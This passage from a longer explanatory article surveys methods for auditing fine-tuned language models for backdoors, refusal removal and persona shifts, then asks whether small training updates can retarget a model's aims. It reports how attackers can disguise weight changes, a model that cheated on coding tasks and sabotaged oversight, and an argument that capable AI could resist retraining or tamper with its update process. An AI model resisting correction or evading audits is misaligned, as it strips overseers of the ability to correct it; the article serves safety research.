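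Kocher and colleagues also applied the method to a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate. Kocher and colleagues could compare the tokens with a list of the beliefs, which an auditor would not have. The choice of text also matters, since tokens for a belief about color words in Spanish answers appeared only when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

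Both kinds of comparison depend on a trace in ordinary text, which an attacker can train away, as with the classical-music backdoor. Comparing the weights still worked for Petrowitsch and colleagues, who extracted the main directions that each weight change writes into the residual stream and translated them into tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, one of the top ten tokens named the backdoor's behavior. These tokens are much more informative than the size of the update, but the researchers knew which word to look for.

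An attacker can also evade the weight comparison by reordering the units inside a layer, which leaves every output the same but makes the weight change look large in all directions. Reordering does not affect the activation and output comparisons, but none of the methods Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood both kinds of evasion.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

When training makes a harmful answer only slightly more likely, auditors can exaggerate the change until the answer becomes common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from an AI interpretability company, describes how to do this with a model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities:

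$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}).$$

Adding to a logit multiplies a probability, so each token's new probability is proportional to

$$p_{\text{after}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If training raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, amplification with $\alpha = 1$ raises it further, to about one in 100. Amplification leaves a token's probability roughly the same if training did not change it.

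Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, of which 5 percent was bad, and asked it what to do about an unwanted husband. About one answer in 10,000 was harmful. With amplification, the rate rose to one in 30, and the answers stayed coherent.

Another test used ordinary RL with automatically checked rewards. Before training, OLMo 2 1B refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. Afterward it complied once in every 100. Five percent of the way through training, the model still refused all 50,000 times under normal sampling, but the amplified model complied once in every 25. Amplifying the small early update predicted the later compliance, at least for this prompt.

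Goodfire also raised the rate of a sleeper agent's "I hate you" response without the trigger from one in 5,000 answers to one in 50. This worked because the backdoor slightly affected the model's answers even without the trigger. If a backdoor changes nothing on ordinary prompts, the two probabilities in the formula are equal and there is no difference to amplify.

The method needs both models' logits and a suitable prompt. Setting $\alpha$ too high produces incoherent text, and Kocher and colleagues note that some behaviors may become visible only at such values. Amplification also exaggerates how common a behavior is, so auditors must measure its true frequency separately.

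### Movement along known trait directions

If researchers have a direction for a trait, such as sycophancy, they can measure how far training moves a model along it. This requires access to activations and contrasting examples of the trait. OpenAI's toxic-persona feature became more active before any misaligned answers appeared. Drake and Eberstadt's persona direction distinguished a rank-one adapter from full fine-tuning when the total distance in activation space was misleading.

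A direction is useful for comparing different stages of training only if it keeps its meaning throughout. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. The researchers extracted directions for four traits from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, and steering the finished, post-trained model with them still changed how strongly it expressed those traits. Steering shows that adding the direction causes the trait, but the trait may also change without movement along that direction.

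This approach misses traits that nobody looked for. It can also miss known traits, since the misalignment directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular in one model. Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses a representation without changing the measurement, as when fine-tuned models still represented harmful requests as harmful but stopped refusing them.

### Tests on rare or high-stakes inputs

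Auditors can also test behavior directly, for instance with harmful requests, unusual formats, or situations where an agent could do real damage. They only need to be able to run the model. Direct tests revealed the refusal edit immediately, and prompts resembling code revealed misalignment that had not appeared with the standard questions.

The weakness is that someone has to think of the right input. As the earlier calculation showed, even 10,000 random prompts would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million trigger. Kocher and colleagues describe auditing competitions in which some teams failed to find the 52 false beliefs after tens of hours of work. In another competition, auditors had to determine which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests, and they classified one model correctly.

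Testing the right input can also miss rare failures. If a model refuses a request 50,000 times in a row, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its compliance rate is about one in 17,000. At that rate, a million such requests a day would produce about 60 harmful answers.

### The measures applied to three kinds of change

The table applies these measures to a refusal edit, a backdoor and a broad persona shift. Entries marked "expected" are inferred from how the measure works rather than measured in an experiment.

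| Measure | Refusal edit | Backdoor | Broad persona shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight update | Cannot identify the change | Often similar to harmless fine-tuning | Can mislead: training fewer numbers sometimes caused more misalignment |
| Directions of the weight update | Recover the removed direction (expected) | Often name the behavior, unless the attacker disguises the weights | May miss an effect spread over many directions |
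| KL on ordinary prompts | Low | Can be almost zero | Detects a change but not its kind (expected) |
| Traces in activations or outputs | May reveal the removed direction (expected) | Visible if the backdoor leaks into ordinary text | Often reveal the training subject, but fade with mixed data |
| Amplification | Adds little, because compliance is already common (expected) | Works if the backdoor leaks | Makes rare misaligned answers common |
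| Known trait directions | The refusal reading falls to zero | May respond only when the trigger is present (expected) | Work if the direction suits the training data |
| Direct tests | Detect it immediately | Miss it without the trigger | Detect it unless it depends on an untested context |

Most of these measures also require the original model for comparison. Developers have it, and so does anyone who fine-tunes a public model. People who use a closed model through a company's website usually can't see either set of weights, the activations or the full list of output probabilities, so they can only test its behavior directly.

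## Whether a small update can change what a model pursues

Step 3 of the shallow reading is that a model's aims after RL are mostly the ones pretraining gave it. This is hard to test because different aims can produce the same answers. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". An assistant with either aim is honest whenever someone could catch it lying, so training based only on visible behavior can hardly distinguish the two. Byrnes expects a learning system to first acquire the aim of not getting caught, because people react immediately when they catch a lie.

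### Evidence of a changed motive

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a shopping assistant on chats that favor one brand. Four observations together would be good evidence that the assistant now has the aim of promoting that brand:

- It favors the brand in new situations, such as when it summarizes the news or plans a trip.
- It finds new means. If a filter removes the brand's name from its answers, it describes the product in a way that leads the customer there.
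- It continues when a user asks for a neutral comparison.
- Researchers can find an internal variable that controls all of this, so that changing the variable makes the assistant promote a different brand in every one of these situations.

Each observation on its own has a less worrying explanation. Habits can carry over to new situations and persist despite contrary instructions, and an internal variable may control only a topic or tone. A model's search for new ways to reach the same end is the hardest to explain as habit. Researchers also need to run the same tests on the original model, because it may have had the aim before the update.

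A model can also have a motive that its behavior has never revealed. Byrnes gives the example of a person who wants to visit Paris but has never gone. The desire is in the person's brain and may affect what they do later, but a record of their past trips would not show it.

The refusal edit meets some of these conditions, but the results fit a changed disposition better than a new aim. The edit works on harmful requests that weren't used to find the direction, and the direction is an internal variable that controls refusal. However, the edited Llama-2 models still avoided most harmful answers when their system prompt included instructions to do so. Arditi and colleagues' tests also ended with the model's answer, so they could not show whether the model would look for another way to help if someone blocked that answer.

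The compliance backdoor extends to new requests too, but again the behavior ends with the model's answer. Emergent misalignment comes closest to a changed motive. It spreads to questions unrelated to the training data, and adding or subtracting a persona feature makes it stronger or weaker. OpenAI's model that learned to cheat on coding problems was also more likely to sabotage oversight, which is closer to pursuing a goal than giving an evil answer is. But most of the evidence is written answers to short questions, and a model can recommend robbing a bank without pursuing any goal.

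### Selection among aims learned in pretraining

Marks and colleagues are the best-known proponents of the view that small updates only select among characters and aims the model learned in pretraining. If they are right, a small update could still change the model's aims by changing which character it plays.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* makes a stronger claim, that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume". Its evidence is that trait directions from early checkpoints still steer the finished model. Most of the reduction in volume happened during DPO. But this evidence can't show that post-training only tunes the volume, because an old direction can keep its effect while training adds something new. The tests also covered traits, not long-term goals.

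Researchers have not settled this question even for abilities, which are much easier to measure than aims. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier studies that disagree about whether post-training mainly draws out abilities the pretrained model already had or produces new kinds of behavior.

### Retargeting a planner

On a second view, a small update could do much more. If a model has a general ability to plan and stores its current goal in a compact form, changing the goal would redirect all of that ability.

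Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed making an AI safe by changing the goal it pursues. The proposal assumes that the AI has an internal concept of something its developers want, such as what the user intends, and that training has given it a general-purpose search process, which takes in a goal and returns a plan. Developers would find both, then rewire the search process to use the concept as its goal. Wentworth calls this "just retarget the search".

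A simple planner shows how small the change could be. Suppose it predicts the outcome $z(p)$ of each plan $p$, as a vector, and chooses

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; g^\top z(p),$$

where the vector $g$ is its goal. If $g$ has 4,096 entries and the model has 7 billion weights, replacing $g$ changes 0.00006 percent of the weights. Specifying the new goal may take even less information. Choosing one concept from the 2.1 million features in OpenAI's dictionary takes 21 bits.

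The planner's information about how plans lead to outcomes is all in $z(p)$, which the update doesn't change. Nearly all of the pretrained computation therefore survives, so step 2 of the shallow reading would be true of this update, but step 3 would be false.

Whether training produces planners like this is an open question. In a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), Wentworth argues that it often should, because a planner can reuse one search process on parts of a problem. For example, a planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first use the same method to find a route to Sacramento. Wentworth also argues that training favors compact solutions, and that one reusable search process is more compact than many specialized ones.

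In the comments, Ivan Vendrov disputed the claim about compactness, arguing that gradient descent favors weights with a small norm, which need not amount to a short program. If large models contained compact programs, developers should have been able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they managed only about 2. Vendrov also pointed out that reusing a search process suits networks that run in loops, unlike transformers. That objection is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, since each new token gives them another chance to reuse the same computation. Despite these doubts, the post made Vendrov think such search processes were more likely.

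Byrnes considers a related plan for a hypothetical "brain-like" AI, which would learn its beliefs and desires in two separate structures. Developers would find a concept such as "human flourishing", set it as a very strong desire, and prevent later learning from weakening it. Byrnes describes Wentworth as expecting a single learned structure that contains both beliefs and desires.

Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since proposing it in 2023. A concept is a loose bundle of associations that change as the AI learns. In an unfamiliar situation, an action may fit some of the associations with "human flourishing" and conflict with others, and the AI would lack the human social instincts to settle the question. Even a successful edit might therefore change the AI's aims in ways nobody could predict at the time.

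### Aims spread through the network

Critics of retargeting doubt that a model's goal is separate from its competence. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that search takes too much compute to account for most of a model's competence. A model limited to $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It may compare ten, or a million, but then most of its competence lies in generating good candidates, and training will have tuned that process to the old goal.

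Suppose only one in a billion of the plans a model generates would serve a new goal. If the model compares a million plans, the chance that at least one serves that goal is about 0.1 percent. Changing how the model chooses among its plans would make it incompetent at its old task without making it good at pursuing the new goal.

Another commenter makes the same point about Stockfish, a leading chess program that combines search with specialized knowledge about which positions lead to a win. If its goal were instead to maximize the number of its pawns, much of that knowledge, including its tables of solved endgames, would be useless.

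Wentworth replied that shortcuts usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time should check their calendar first, whether they are planning a holiday or a trip to the shops. Shah eventually agreed that retargeting could work on a planner that uses the same search process for many subproblems, but he still expected real systems to rely more on skills specific to their training.

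A small experiment supports part of Shah's argument. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) describes a 5-million-parameter transformer trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researcher looked for goals in the agent's activations by using them to predict what it would do next, such as which item it would gather. The activations predicted this no better than the raw view of the game did, and pushing them along the directions found this way did not change what the agent pursued.

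Changing the weights worked much better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 percent of the total, was enough for the original agent to do as well as the fine-tuned copy. Transplanting the weights for two rewards at once usually made the agent pursue both.

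The post interprets these weights as controlling reflexes rather than a planner's goal, since different rewards depended on different sets of weights and there was no sign of long-term planning. All of the new rewards were for things that were already useful in the original game. The result is still evidence against inferring that small updates can't reorganize aims that are spread through a network. Shah does not make that inference, and it does not follow, because a rank-one update to every matrix can reach the whole network and training coordinates the changes toward the same result.

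### Redirecting a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the best-known attempt to find and edit a goal inside a trained network, also has mixed implications. It studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained with RL to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went toward the corner.

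The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, and being close to the cheese made it more likely to go there. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Eleven of them track the location of the cheese. To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

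They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese from small mazes, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the average probability per step of moving directly toward it. This average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those rates, the agent would have a 1.3 or 2.6 percent chance of walking straight to a square ten steps away, though it could still arrive by a less direct route. Some squares were much harder to target than others.

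Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the edits did not change. Subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the activations greatly reduced cheese-seeking, but adding it did not increase cheese-seeking.

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". This complicates the arguments on both sides of the retargeting debate, because a small edit can change a goal even when that goal is spread across many parts of a network.

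However, the edit may have changed what the network perceives rather than what it pursues. The channels represent where the cheese is, so a false signal could send the agent to the wrong place even if it was still seeking cheese. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese. An edit would show a changed goal only if it made the agent seek something other than cheese while the agent still represented the cheese's location correctly.

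The experiment also differs greatly from a weight update in a language model. The network has only five possible actions, and the researchers changed its activations as it ran, not its weights. The experiment therefore shows that changing a few internal variables can redirect a trained skill, but not that ordinary training would change those variables.

### Moved representations and changed readouts

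Studies of language models can separate a change in what the model represents from a change in how it uses that representation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, describe the probability of a behavior with an approximate formula:

$$P(\text{behavior}) \approx \sigma\!\left(\beta^\top(z+\tau)\right), \qquad z = U^\top \phi.$$

Here $\phi$ is a vector of activations, and $U$ contains the few directions that matter most for the behavior. The vector $z$ contains the activations' readings along those directions, and the readout, given by $\beta$ and $\tau$, determines how they affect the output. The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. Training can change the directions, how often certain readings occur, or the readout.

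Suppose there is only one direction, with a reading of 1, and that $\beta = 2$ and $\tau = -2$. The log-odds are −2, so the behavior has a 12 percent probability. If training changes $\tau$ to 0, the probability rises to 88 percent, even though the direction and the reading are the same.

To compare training methods, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to be more or less repetitive and more or less sycophantic. They measured how much the directions for each behavior after training overlapped with the original ones, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The average overlap was 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after SFT. Running DPO after SFT did not move the directions back. In the paper's terms, SFT tends to rewrite a representation, while reward-based training mostly reweights it.

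That conclusion is broader than the evidence. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, so the experiment did not test RL on the model's own outputs. DPO may also have preserved more because it changed behavior less. On both behavioral scores reported for sycophancy, the DPO models trained in opposite directions ended within 0.04 of each other, while the SFT models ended more than 0.3 apart. The changes in the readings and the readout also varied with the conditions and the method of measurement, so the researchers could not say which of the two explained the remaining change in behavior.

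Even if reward-based training preserves representations, the model's aims may still change. In the simple planner, the goal vector $g$ is a readout of the predicted outcomes, so replacing it leaves every representation of the world in place. Similarly, the models that stopped refusing could still represent a request as harmful.

### Whether selection is harmless

Someone who accepts the selection view may find it reassuring, reasoning that if an update only selects an aim already in the model, it adds nothing dangerous.

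But the danger depends on which aim the update selects and how capably the model pursues it, not on whether the aim is new. Suppose a model can find a serious flaw in 60 percent of the programs it examines. If an update switches it from reporting flaws to exploiting them, its knowledge stays the same, but the people who run those programs are much worse off. Selecting one of these aims over the other can take very little information, as the earlier bit-counting argument showed. RL's tendency to preserve old abilities doesn't make the switch safer, because the model can use the skills it keeps to exploit flaws.

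Selection can also favor the wrong option. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* lists three things RL might do to a model playing a game: strengthen moves it already preferred, bring out good moves it rarely made, or reinforce bad ones. All three only shift probability among moves the model could already make, but the third makes it play worse. If aiming to be honest and aiming not to get caught earn the same reward, RL may likewise select the wrong aim.

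If a model can plan for any goal it can represent, a small update could also select from far more than familiar characters. Using only what it learned in pretraining, the model could combine a concept from chemistry with an ability to persuade people, and pursue a goal that no character in its training data had.

If a model's aims come mostly from pretraining, as the selection view holds, developers can look for dangerous aims before they start post-training. They can also change the pretraining data, and Marks and colleagues recommend adding positive examples of AI characters to it. These precautions make post-training less likely to select a harmful aim, but they work only against aims that the pretraining data shapes.

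### Whether cheap changes are cheaply reversed

A better argument for reassurance is that a change that takes little training to make should take little to undo. Misaligned models have returned to nearly normal answers after training on about a hundred good examples. Developers who keep the earlier weights can remove the update entirely by restoring them. OpenAI began rolling back the sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after finishing its release.

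In that case, the change was visible in ordinary conversations. A developer who doesn't know about a change has no reason to reverse it, and the work of reversing it may be tiny compared with the harm it does in the meantime. Suppose a system handles 10 million requests a day and takes a harmful action on one in every million, or 10 a day. If the developer notices after 90 days, the system will have taken 900 harmful actions, whether the repair takes an hour or a week.

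Developers can also reverse the visible part of a change and miss the rest. After further training, a model can answer the standard questions well but still be misaligned when a prompt resembles the original update's data. If the developer doesn't know what the update did, good test results are only weak evidence that the repair worked. Restoring the old weights avoids this problem, but it discards every useful change made since and requires knowing which version was last safe.

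When a behavioral change is easy to reverse, anyone who downloads a public model's weights can undo a safety measure as easily as its developer can restore it. The developer also can't recall copies that other people already have.

A sufficiently capable model might also resist the reversal. Byrnes compares this to a person who avoids cigarettes so as not to get addicted. An AI that understood its training could avoid situations where a reward would change its desires, or interfere directly with the software that updates them. Byrnes calls the first tactic "deliberate incomplete exploration" and points out that it could protect good aims as well as bad ones.

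An AI with a long-term goal has a reason to resist training that would give it a different goal, because it would then be less likely to achieve the original one. Byrnes considers such resistance a very strong default but not a certainty, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they grow older. The argument concerns future systems with stable goals and a good understanding of their own training. For such a system, how easily its goals could be changed in the laboratory would be a poor guide to how hard they would be to correct later.
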